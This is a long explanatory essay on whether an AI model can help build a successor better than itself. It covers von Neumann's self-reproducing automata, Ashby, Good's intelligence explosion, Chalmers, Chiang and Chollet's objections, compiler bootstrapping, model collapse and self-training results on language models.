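# The bootstrap problem in AI self-improvement: can a model help build a model better than itself?

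## The argument that a model cannot build its own superior

The bootstrap problem in AI self-improvement is the question of whether an AI system can help build a system better than itself. Developers already use their current models to write code, prepare training data and run experiments for the models that will replace them. Some researchers expect this work to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps make a better one, which is then better at making the next. Others consider the idea circular. They reason that a model can contribute only the abilities it has, so whatever it helps build should be no better than it is. This is the bootstrap argument, named after the impossible feat of lifting oneself off the ground by one's own bootstraps. Here, the builder is the model that helps with the work, and the successor is the later model that the work produces.

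### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers design the network and write the software that trains it. The next step is pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct piece slightly more probable. A model gets most of its information about the world from this stage.

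Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or a request with a program that fulfils it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt is scored, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people, another model, or an automatic check, such as a program that runs the model's code and counts the tests it passes. Finally, the developers evaluate the model on problems that were not used in training, and decide whether to release it and what to change next time.

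A current model can help at each of these steps. It can write the training software or make it faster, clean the pretraining text and add to it, and write worked examples for fine-tuning. It can also set and grade the tasks for reinforcement learning, run the evaluation, and suggest the next experiment. How much of what the model has learned reaches its successor depends on the kind of help. Writing the chemistry answers for fine-tuning passes on what the model has learned about chemistry, including its mistakes, while speeding up the training code passes on none of it.

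People have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* in September 2026. The same article reports that AI companies disagree about the term recursive self-improvement. Some apply it whenever AI feeds into the making of models, others only to a process that runs without people. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, which quotes him, adds that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. The models' share of the work has grown since, and Anthropic now says its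 model Claude leads about a quarter of its model research, under human supervision.

### The argument in premises

In steps, the bootstrap argument runs as follows.

1. A successor gains an ability only if its builder can supply that ability, or can recognise it when it turns up.
2. A builder cannot supply an ability that it lacks.
3. A builder cannot recognise an ability above its own.
4. So the successor stays at or below its builder's ceiling.

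A model's ceiling is the best it can do on a kind of task with a stated budget of attempts, time and computing. Leaving out the budget changes the argument. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) sketches a proof that does leave it out. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but then rewrites its own code and solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the program's method of solution, in which case the program could solve the problem all along, contradicting the assumption that it could not. By this argument, no program can make itself able to solve a problem it could not solve before.

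The proof counts a program as "able" to do anything it could do after rewriting itself. In that sense, a newborn baby is already able to do calculus, but people who ask whether a model can build its superior don't mean "able" that way. The contradiction disappears if the program has a time limit, because it could not solve the problem in an hour before the rewriting and can afterwards. Yampolskiy offers the proof only as an attempt, and he says that whether a system can deliberately invent a more capable one is an open problem.

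Premise 1 is true only if nothing except the builder can contribute to the successor, which is almost never the case in practice. The pretraining text comes from millions of people, and a larger network with more training usually beats a smaller one, whoever wrote the code. The successor can also learn from outside signals, which are tests of success that don't depend on the model's own opinion, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, a measured running time or an experiment. A defender of the argument can reply that people may make a better successor possible by adding text and machines, but that the builder's own help adds nothing above the builder's own level. This weaker claim is harder to refute, because a better successor counts against it only if the improvement can be traced to the builder's help.

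Premise 2 would be true by definition if "supply" always meant handing over a finished skill, but a builder can also supply the means of getting a skill it lacks, such as a learning program or a graded set of exercises. The premise also requires that rare successes count for nothing. A model that finds a correct proof once in 200 attempts has a correct proof to pass on, provided that something can pick it out from the 199 failures.

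The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which requires checking an answer to be as hard as finding it. This is false for many tasks. Finding the two factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 times 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. The premise looks about right for other tasks. Judging whether a line of research will pay off in two years, or whether a new theory is deep or merely odd, may be as hard as coming up with the research or the theory. Yampolskiy lists testing intelligence above the tester's own level as an unsolved problem, and adds that changes to a general system tend to be trade-offs. If one version plays better chess and another better poker, it is unclear which is the improvement.

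A related argument is that every system may be too complex to understand itself, and may get further from understanding itself as it grows. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle and gives the example of a squirrel, which cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. The obstacle matters only if a builder must understand a mind to improve on it, which seems doubtful, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

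### Von Neumann's builders and Ashby's stoker

The argument is older than the field of AI. In a 1948 lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann started from the intuition behind it. An automaton that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of it, as well as the machinery to read that description and carry it out. The builder should therefore be more complicated than the machine it builds, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complicated.

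Von Neumann avoided this problem by separating the builder from the plans. His machine operates in a reservoir full of floating elementary parts. Automaton A is a general constructor, which assembles these parts into whatever object its instruction describes. Automaton B copies instructions. A controller, C, makes A build the object and B copy the instruction, then puts the copy inside the new object and releases it. If the instruction describes A + B + C, the combination reproduces itself. If the instruction also describes another automaton, F, the combination produces both a copy of itself and F. This is not circular, because the machine exists before its description does.

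A can build something larger and more complicated than itself, but von Neumann noted that this requires a longer instruction, which has to supply whatever complexity A lacks. This doesn't explain where better instructions come from. He observed that arbitrary changes to an instruction behave much like mutations. They are usually lethal, but a change in the part that describes F leaves the machine able to reproduce and alters only its by-product. He concluded that complication is "probably degenerative" at its lower levels, where automata can make only simpler automata, and that this stops being a general rule above some minimum level. In a later passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann wrote that above the critical size the process "can become explosive".

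Von Neumann's lecture gives no figure for the threshold and does not rigorously define complication, and a more complicated machine is not necessarily a more able one. But he did establish that no general law limits builders to making lesser products. To work, the bootstrap argument has to show where the supply of better instructions runs out.

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) said that a machine "might well defeat the program designer". Two years later W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), published "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" Ashby was also addressing a well-known argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. An editor's introduction to his *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*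 (1956), in a later collection, summarizes his answer. A machine can show more design than its designer put in if it can use information from its own experience, and its true designer is then the engineer together with the environment that sends the information.

Ashby's 1956 paper contains the bootstrap argument almost word for word. He attributes it to a critic, who holds that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang and the AI researcher François Chollet have since raised similar objections. Ashby replied that a medieval engineer, who knew levers and pulleys, would have sworn that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. Yet a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running. This breaks no law of physics, because the process has two stages. The stoker lifts coal into the furnace,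 and the coal then burns, releasing much more energy than he spent lifting it.

Ashby held that intelligence is mostly selection. New ideas are easy to produce, and even a kaleidoscope can generate them all day, but picking the right one is rare. Selection can also happen in two stages. If a man choosing between two plumbers settles on Green, he has made one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is 15.6 bits. The man's small choice has led to a much larger selection that he did not make himself. Ashby had also built a device that worked this way, the homeostat, which had to keep four needles at rest in their central positions. When something disturbed it, it tried settings from a stock of about 300,000, taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled. Ashby had specified only where the needles should come to rest, and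 he did not know in advance which settings would bring them there.

This is a good answer to premise 2, but it has two requirements. The designer need not know the solution but must be able to build something that detects one. The search must also finish in reasonable time, and Ashby saw that this was the serious difficulty. If a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, and only the complete combination can pass or fail, there are 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations to try, too many for any machine. If each component passes or fails separately, 100,000 trials suffice, which take a little over a day at one per second. A machine can therefore far surpass its designer if the test gives credit for partly correct solutions, but even an accurate test is of no practical use if it only ever reports failure.

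### Good's explosion and Chalmers's premise

The statistician I. J. Good disagreed with the critic, and most talk of runaway self-improvement goes back to his argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argues, the machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

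An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, so it can design something better than any machine that people could design. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds the missing step: if people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is itself one of the machines that people can design, so it can design something better than itself. But this reasoning assumes that people have already made a machine that surpasses them at everything. The bootstrap argument denies that a builder can build its superior, so anyone who accepts it will reject that premise. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, had required less, only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, but this assumes the disputed point even more openly.

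A second gap is in the claim that the improvement repeats. Good's definition compares the first machine with people. An explosion also requires the second machine to be a better designer than the first, the third a better designer than the second, and so on, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Chalmers makes this an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and names three ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. Returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or greater intelligence may not bring greater skill in design.

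Chalmers's argument works if the thesis holds for a hundred or so steps within one family of systems, provided those steps add up to a large enough gain. He also shows how to make the argument without a general notion of intelligence. It can instead use any self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where having more of it brings at least proportionately more power to create systems that have it. His example is programming ability. If programming ability grows without limit, only the abilities that go along with it also grow, perhaps including some kinds of reasoning. Whether any particular ability one cares about is among them is an open question.

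### Four senses of "smarter"

People who disagree about the bootstrap argument often have different abilities in mind when they call a successor smarter. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. Yampolskiy distinguishes between gains in efficiency, lower error rates, and fundamental improvements in a method. The four-part division below is this report's own, made for comparing cases of AI-assisted research.

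Suppose a builder gets one attempt at each of 100 problems and solves 30 on average. It solves 20 of the problems every time. It solves another 25 on two attempts out of five, which adds an average of ten per run. It never solves the remaining 55, however many attempts it gets.

With a speed gain, the successor gives the same answers faster or more cheaply. The count stays at 30, and the cost of the run falls, say to a tenth. With a reliability gain, the successor always solves problems that the builder solved only sometimes. The count rises to 45, but the builder could already solve all 45 on at least some attempts. A new ability is something the builder could not do at any practical budget. If the successor solves five of the 55 problems beyond the builder's reach and is otherwise unchanged, the count rises from 30 to 35. This looks like a smaller improvement on a chart than the rise to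 45, but it is the only one of the two that adds problems the builder could not solve.

Research judgement is the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and to tell when a line of work has failed. The count does not measure it, because somebody else chose the 100 problems. A successor with better judgement might see that 60 of them do not matter and replace them with better ones, or drop a hopeless approach after an hour instead of a week.

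Speed can improve reliability. A model that runs at a tenth of the cost can make ten attempts for the price of one, and if it solves a problem two times in five, the probability that at least one of ten attempts is correct is over 99%. But a checker is then needed to identify the correct answer, and with a checker the builder also solves about 45 problems when it makes ten attempts at each. So whether a successor with a reliability gain has exceeded its builder's ceiling depends on the budget. With one attempt per problem, it solves 45 to the builder's 30, but with ten attempts and a checker, the two are level. The bootstrap argument is therefore easy to refute as a claim about speed or about reliability at a fixed budget. This need not trouble its defenders much, since they presumably have in mind new ability or research judgement. Premise 3 is most plausible for research judgement, where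 checkers are scarce.

### Exceeding the builder, and speeding up

Whether a successor can exceed its builder at all is a separate question from whether repeated gains speed up, hold steady or fade, though discussions of self-improvement often conflate the two. Answering one does not settle the other.

Suppose the first builder scores 100 on some scale of ability, and its successors show the diminishing returns that Chalmers describes. Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on take them to 110, then 115.5, then about 118. Each is better than the model that built it, so the bootstrap argument is false at every step, but the series never gets past about 121. With a steady 10% gain per generation, the fifth successor would score 161. If each gain were double the last, it would score about 865. All three series begin with the same first successor, so an experiment in which one model builds a slightly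 better one cannot show which series it belongs to. The outcome also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

Speed gains alone can make progress accelerate, even if no machine gains a new ability. Chalmers quotes an argument for this that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are machines running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Speed grows without limit in that time, although no machine in the series can do anything that the first could not have done given longer. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop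 the process somewhere, and Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate, but the logic is still sound.

The claim that a model can build a better one is separate from the claim that such improvement will quickly produce machines far more intelligent than people, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. His argument is compatible with any number of models each building a slightly better successor. Economic models of how quickly AI would improve depend largely on the returns to research, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles once. The premises of the bootstrap argument concern only whether a model can build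 a better one.

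## A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler can help build its own successor, a process programmers call bootstrapping. It translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Since a compiler is itself a program, it has its own source code, which it can translate like any other.

The first compiler for a new language needs outside help, because nothing can translate that language yet. Niklaus Wirth wrote the first compiler for his language Pascal in Fortran, an older language. At MIT in 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp itself. They ran it inside an interpreter, which carries out source code without translating it first, and improved it until it could compile its own source.

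### One gain, then a fixed point

Ted Chiang built an argument on this case in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a March 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he was responding to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chiang starts with a slow compiler that produces fast code. When it compiles its own source, the result is a fast compiler that also produces fast code. Compiling the source again produces only another copy of the fast compiler.

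Some invented running times show where the gain comes from. Suppose a programmer has an old compiler that produces slow machine code. She writes the source of a new compiler that makes any program it translates run four times as fast. The old compiler translates this source into build A. Build A then translates the same source into build B, and B translates it into build C. The programmer compiles a payroll program with each build.

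| Compiler | What translated it | Time to compile the payroll program | Time the payroll program then takes to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old compiler | – | 40 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Build A | Old compiler | 60 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Build B | Build A | 15 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Build C | Build B | 15 seconds | 3 seconds |

Build A uses the better methods but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its machine code. Build B, compiled by A, uses the same methods and runs four times as fast. Build C, compiled by B, is identical to B, because A and B apply the same rules to the same source. Further rounds would change nothing, so the process has reached a fixed point.

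So B improves on A only in speed. A can compile anything B can, but takes four times as long, and both produce the same payroll program. The better methods came from the programmer, who wrote them into the source before the first build. Compiling the source did not improve them, because a compiler must not change what a program does.

Engineers use the fixed point as a test. *Makefile Targets*, a page in the manual for the widely used free compiler GCC, describes a build in three stages that correspond to A, B and C. The last two should match, and a mismatch points to a bug. Without that comparison, the third build is "completely redundant", according to a reply on GCC's help mailing list under the heading *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories*.

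There are two ways to get a little more out of the process. The first is profiling, which GCC offers as a build option. It records how the compiler behaves when it runs and uses the record to guide the next translation. This outside signal brings a further speed gain, usually a modest one. The second way requires a compiler that searches for improvements until its time runs out. A faster build gets further through the search, so compiling again finds more improvements. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. The extra speed brings the total gain to 24% in the second round and 24.8% in the third, and it never passes 25%.

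Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to be very powerful, but he agrees with Chiang about the compiler. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he compares a compiler that compiles itself to a man earning $100,000 a year who buys one bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. The man's income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. To get compound growth, he would have to keep reinvesting what he earns.

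Yudkowsky's test for a strong loop is to add something from outside and see whether the rate of progress rises. He guessed that if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to use computers ten years older, or could use ones from ten years in the future, the usual 18 months between generations of chips would change by only a month or so. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on machines that old, and Yudkowsky admitted he had no inside knowledge of the work. But the test is a good one, and it applies equally to AI companies. Their loop is strong only if a better model makes a noticeable difference to how soon the next one arrives or how good it is, which takes more than using models in research.

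### Single minds and civilisations

Chiang needs other arguments against a program that redesigns itself instead of just translating itself, and one of them is about I.Q. If intelligence were enough to create more intelligence, people with very high I.Q.s should be able to raise other people's. Yet nobody knows how to take someone from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than going beyond the highest human scores. This shows that being intelligent isn't enough to know how to create intelligence. The argument is weaker when applied to AI, because developers can change a model, test it, and restore a saved copy if the change was a mistake, which no one can do with a brain.

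Chiang gives another example, in which a program as capable as an average human programmer works alone for the equivalent of a hundred person-years. It would write an enormous amount of code, but Chiang doubts that it would produce an AI better than itself. That would take a research breakthrough, which more time doesn't guarantee an average programmer. His point is strong, because working faster doesn't replace research judgement.

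Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, though "not at the level of individuals but at the level of human civilization". The commentary *Until Its Time Comes* quotes this and mostly agrees. People inherit tools and knowledge from earlier generations and use them to make better ones, which no mind could do alone.

François Chollet had made much the same case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not raise the output of the whole line. He thought civilisation might eventually produce an AI more intelligent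 than any one person, but that this AI, like a person, could not build something more intelligent than itself.

Chollet also appealed to history. Science, military empires and personal investment all use their own output to grow, but he argued that bottlenecks and opposing forces have kept each of them from growing explosively. Physics, for instance, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He does not object to self-improvement itself. His research lab, Ndea, is trying to build AI that adds new building blocks to its own library as it solves problems, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

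Yudkowsky answered him the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He agrees that no mind would do well in every conceivable universe, but argues that the actual universe has regular patterns and that some minds can exploit far more of them than others. People have walked on the Moon, though evolution did nothing to prepare them for it. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its situation, yet humans still became much more intelligent than chimpanzees. The reply refutes the claim that situation sets a hard limit on intelligence. It leaves open how much experience an AI would need, as Yudkowsky more or less concedes when he says that proving some experience is necessary doesn't prove it would take thirty years rather than three days.

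Yudkowsky's main evidence on whether a single mind can outdo a civilisation is the board game Go. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero overtook it after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes get further than a whole civilisation has. Yudkowsky then asks why building an AI should be different from winning a board game. One plausible answer is that the rules of Go settle who has won, so the program gets an outside signal from every game it plays, whereas no rule settles whether a research idea was good.

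Chollet also wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster. They would have to run smaller experiments and spend much of their time waiting for results, so progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000. Both numbers are guesses, but it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all.

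Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky makes a very strong argument from history. Chollet claimed that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor in each period, and Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has done roughly that. But an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so a system can compound without exploding. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has not sped up in recent decades. He blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hinder a single unified AI, but he offers little evidence for that explanation.

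### Whether copies make a research community

Chiang and Chollet both compare civilisation with a single mind, but a company with one trained model can run thousands of copies of it at once. Yudkowsky had allowed for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he writes of "agencies" instead of "agents" to include well-coordinated groups. Chiang's lone programmer is a poor comparison for copies of a language model, because they can divide up a problem, check each other's work, and start out with much of what civilisation has written down.

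Still, a large group is not necessarily a good research community. Yudkowsky himself cites a chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, guided by four masters. He uses it to show that one strong mind can defeat a thousand times as much brain matter, but it is also evidence against relying on many copies of an AI system. He attributes the crowd's inefficiency to the slowness of human speech. AI systems might find faster ways to share their thoughts, though today's language-model agents also communicate largely in written messages.

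Copies may also share blind spots. Suppose each of ten researchers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in an experiment, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But suppose training has left a model unable to notice a certain kind of flaw, which accounts for 30% of all flaws. Ten copies of that model will all miss the flaw 30% of the time. Real copies fall between these extremes because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Developers can add variety by mixing models with different training. Adding more copies of the same model won't catch an error that every copy makes, so the bootstrap argument's point about recognition also applies to a group.

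An experiment can expose such an error, even if no copy could have found it by reasoning. Yudkowsky's reply contains an example of this, although he uses it for another purpose. Someone in 1517 could not have recognised the design for an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the relation between pressure and temperature, but they would have recognised it quickly once the room got cold.

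Experiments take time. If a project needs ten days of thought and twenty days of training runs, and copies of a model do the thinking a hundred times faster, the project still takes a little over twenty days instead of thirty, a speed-up of about 1.5. Smaller experiments would help, as Yudkowsky says, provided that their results also hold for large models. For this reason, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models research labour and compute separately. Better AI supplies more labour, while the compute for experiments stays fixed. Running many copies therefore answers Chiang's objection about isolation, but the copies would still need experiments to correct the mistakes they share, and they would often have to wait for the results.

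### Whether an AI laboratory resembles the compiler

A new compiler that changed what a payroll program did would need fixing, but developers would usually consider a training run a waste if the model gave exactly the same answers as before. A compiler's source code determines how it translates every program, whereas what a model can do depends on the data and scores used in training as well as the training code. Running the same code on better data can therefore produce a better model, so the process need not reach a fixed point after one round.

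Part of a laboratory's work does resemble the compiler. A model may rewrite the training software to do the same calculations in half the time. That change alone only adds speed, but the developers can use the saved time to train a larger network or to train for longer, and the successor may be able to do things that the model that rewrote the software could not. In Yudkowsky's bond analogy, they are reinvesting the interest. Chiang's example is correct about compilers, but it doesn't show that AI research must stop after a single gain.

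Escaping the fixed point does not guarantee continued improvement either. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules for revising rules. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its revisions led to fewer and fewer improvements, even with Lenat pruning the rules, and eventually he could get none. Hall (2007) reported in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build an indefinitely self-improving system had failed consistently for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy".

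Those failures show that a program can change its own behaviour and still run out of improvements, but they came before large language models and don't prove that every such attempt must fail. A training run can also make a model worse, for instance by passing on its builder's mistakes.

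## A language model trained on its own answers

The bootstrap argument is strongest when a language model both writes the answers and judges them. Suppose a model writes several answers to each of many questions and picks the ones it rates highest. Developers then train it further on those picks, and the successor can repeat the process. This is a closed loop, because nobody adds new text, looks up the correct answers or runs an experiment. Premise 1 of the argument, that nothing except the builder contributes to the successor, is false of most AI development but nearly true here.

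Developers have two good reasons to want a model to improve by training on its own answers. Human-written text is limited, but a model can write as much as they will pay for. And a company that already has the best model has no better model whose answers it could use as training data.

### The data-processing inequality

In a closed loop, information about the world can reach the successor only along a single chain:

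world → data → model → synthetic text → successor

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. According to a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, it can never increase along a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before:

I(world; successor) ≤ I(world; synthetic text) ≤ I(world; model) ≤ I(world; data)

Suppose a model finished training before last night's football match. It can write a million match reports and select the most plausible, but a successor trained on them will have no more information about the match than the model had. This is true even though the successor usually starts as a copy of the model and can therefore keep information that the reports leave out.

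The theorem applies only when the successor has no source of information about the world except the model's answers. If a person discards bad answers, or a computer runs the model's code to test whether it works, the successor gets information from a second source.

### What computation can add

The inequality limits information, which is not the same as ability. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but they determine the best move in every position. A player who works out a winning line learns only what the rules already implied, but she can now win a game she would otherwise have lost.

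*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates the difference with a search through a list of 1,024 positions, one of which holds a 1 and the rest 0. The full list identifies the position of the 1, which is worth 10 bits. A reader with time to inspect only half the list will find the 1 half the time, gaining 10 bits, and otherwise rule out half the positions, gaining 1 bit, so on average she gets 5.5 bits. With enough time, she gets all 10 bits from the same list. How much of the total set by the inequality a reader can use therefore depends on her computing budget.

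A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and choosing the most probable next token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable complete answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that finding the most probable complete answer can be computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of an existing answer is easy. A model may therefore assign a higher probability to another answer than to the one it normally gives. Training can make the model normally give the more probable answer without adding any information about the world.

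### Three questions and fifty votes

One simple way for a model to judge its own answers is to take a vote. Suppose it answers each question 50 times, and developers train it to always give the most common answer. The effect depends on how the model's errors are distributed, as three invented questions show.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answers | Result of a typical vote | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
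| A | 40% of attempts | Twelve different ones, 5% each | Right answer wins, with about 20 votes to 2 or 3 for each rival | Always right |
| B | 10% of attempts | One at 30%, the rest scattered | Wrong answer wins, with about 15 votes to 5 | Always wrong |
| C | Never | Any pattern | A wrong answer wins | Always wrong |

On question A, the model is wrong more often than right, but its wrong answers vary, so the right answer wins the vote almost every time. Training on the winning answers makes the model much more reliable. On question B, the model's most common answer is wrong, so the same procedure trains it to repeat that mistake, and taking more votes only makes this more certain. On question C, none of the model's answers is right, so voting cannot select a right one.

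On a test with 50 questions like A, 30 like B and 20 like C, the builder would get about 23 right with one attempt per question, and the successor would get 50. With 50 attempts per question, the builder would answer about 80 correctly at least once, while the successor would still answer only 50. The successor's single-attempt score is more than double the builder's, but it can no longer answer 30 questions that the builder sometimes could.

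An outside checker would help with questions like B. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in 50 attempts is over 99%, and the checker would pick it out however rare it was. A checker would not help with question C, because none of the attempts is right.

### Model collapse

If developers skip the choosing and simply train on everything the model writes, even the gain on question A disappears. Zenil and his co-authors show this with the usual training objective. Let Q be the builder's probabilities for different texts and R the successor's. The average penalty that training tries to minimise is

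H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term, the entropy of Q, measures how varied the builder's text is and does not depend on the successor. The second term is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise, so perfect training yields an exact copy of the builder.

Real training uses a finite sample, so the copy is not exact. If a fact appears in one of every thousand texts that a model writes, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of missing it. A successor that learns only from that sample cannot recover the fact. Zenil and colleagues find that, in a simplified model with repeated sampling and no other training effects, each generation loses on average 1/N of its diversity, where N is the number of samples per generation. Diversity here is the chance that two random outputs differ. With a thousand samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 700 generations.

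*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with introducing the idea of model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it as the gradual decline of models that repeatedly train on their own output, and attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues led to predictions that AI-written text on the internet would ruin future models. But the worst results came when synthetic data replaced the real data in every generation, which developers don't need to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data.

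Even when real data is kept, however, a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data can end up worse than one trained purely on real data, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted with a mixture. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse and partly about how much real data each generation gets.

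Zenil and colleagues work out a simple case of the second question, in which each generation is a weighted average of the real distribution and the previous model. If the weight on real data falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, even though the weight on real data is by then only about 1%. If the weight falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains forever. The share of real data can shrink towards zero without causing collapse if it doesn't shrink too fast.

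### The gap between generating and verifying

For a closed loop to improve a model, the model has to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

If 30% of a model's answers are right, and 38% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is eight percentage points. A gap of zero means the model's judgement is no better than choosing at random.

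The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, collecting 128 answers per question and having each model judge its own. Depending on the version, the model labelled each answer correct or incorrect, gave it a score with reasons, or compared answers in a knockout tournament. On school mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less under nearly every method, even though they got a fair number of problems right. With some methods, the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved rose steadily with the computing power used to pretrain it.

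On trivia questions, the loop failed for models of every size. The largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering by its own judgement changed this by less than one percentage point. A model that has never come across a fact can't recognise it in a list of candidates. Premise 3 of the bootstrap argument, that a builder can't recognise an ability above its own, fits this case well.

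A task that is easy to check in principle can still be hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet on small puzzles only the largest of the four Qwen-2 models benefited from checking its own answers. It solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it kept were correct. The smaller models couldn't check the grids reliably, possibly because their training text contained plenty of graded mathematics but little Sudoku.

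Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. On school mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for a model with 72 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion. Some of the apparent gain in the first round came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning. Over successive rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model also solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts, as happens on questions like B. Song and colleagues suggest that the models discard rare correct answers because they fail to recognise them.

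### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues call this kind of training "sharpening" because it concentrates a model's probability on the answers it already rates highest. In their main version, the model writes many answers to each question, keeps the one it gives the highest probability, and learns to produce that answer directly.

The number of attempts needed depends on how often the model gives its preferred answer. If that answer appears once in 20 attempts, finding it takes about 20 attempts, but if it appears once in a billion, sampling is impractical. Huang and colleagues express this as a coverage coefficient, the average over all questions of 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives its preferred answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs more samples as this coefficient grows. A method that deliberately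 explores unusual answers can find the preferred answer with fewer samples on some kinds of model, but that answer may still be wrong.

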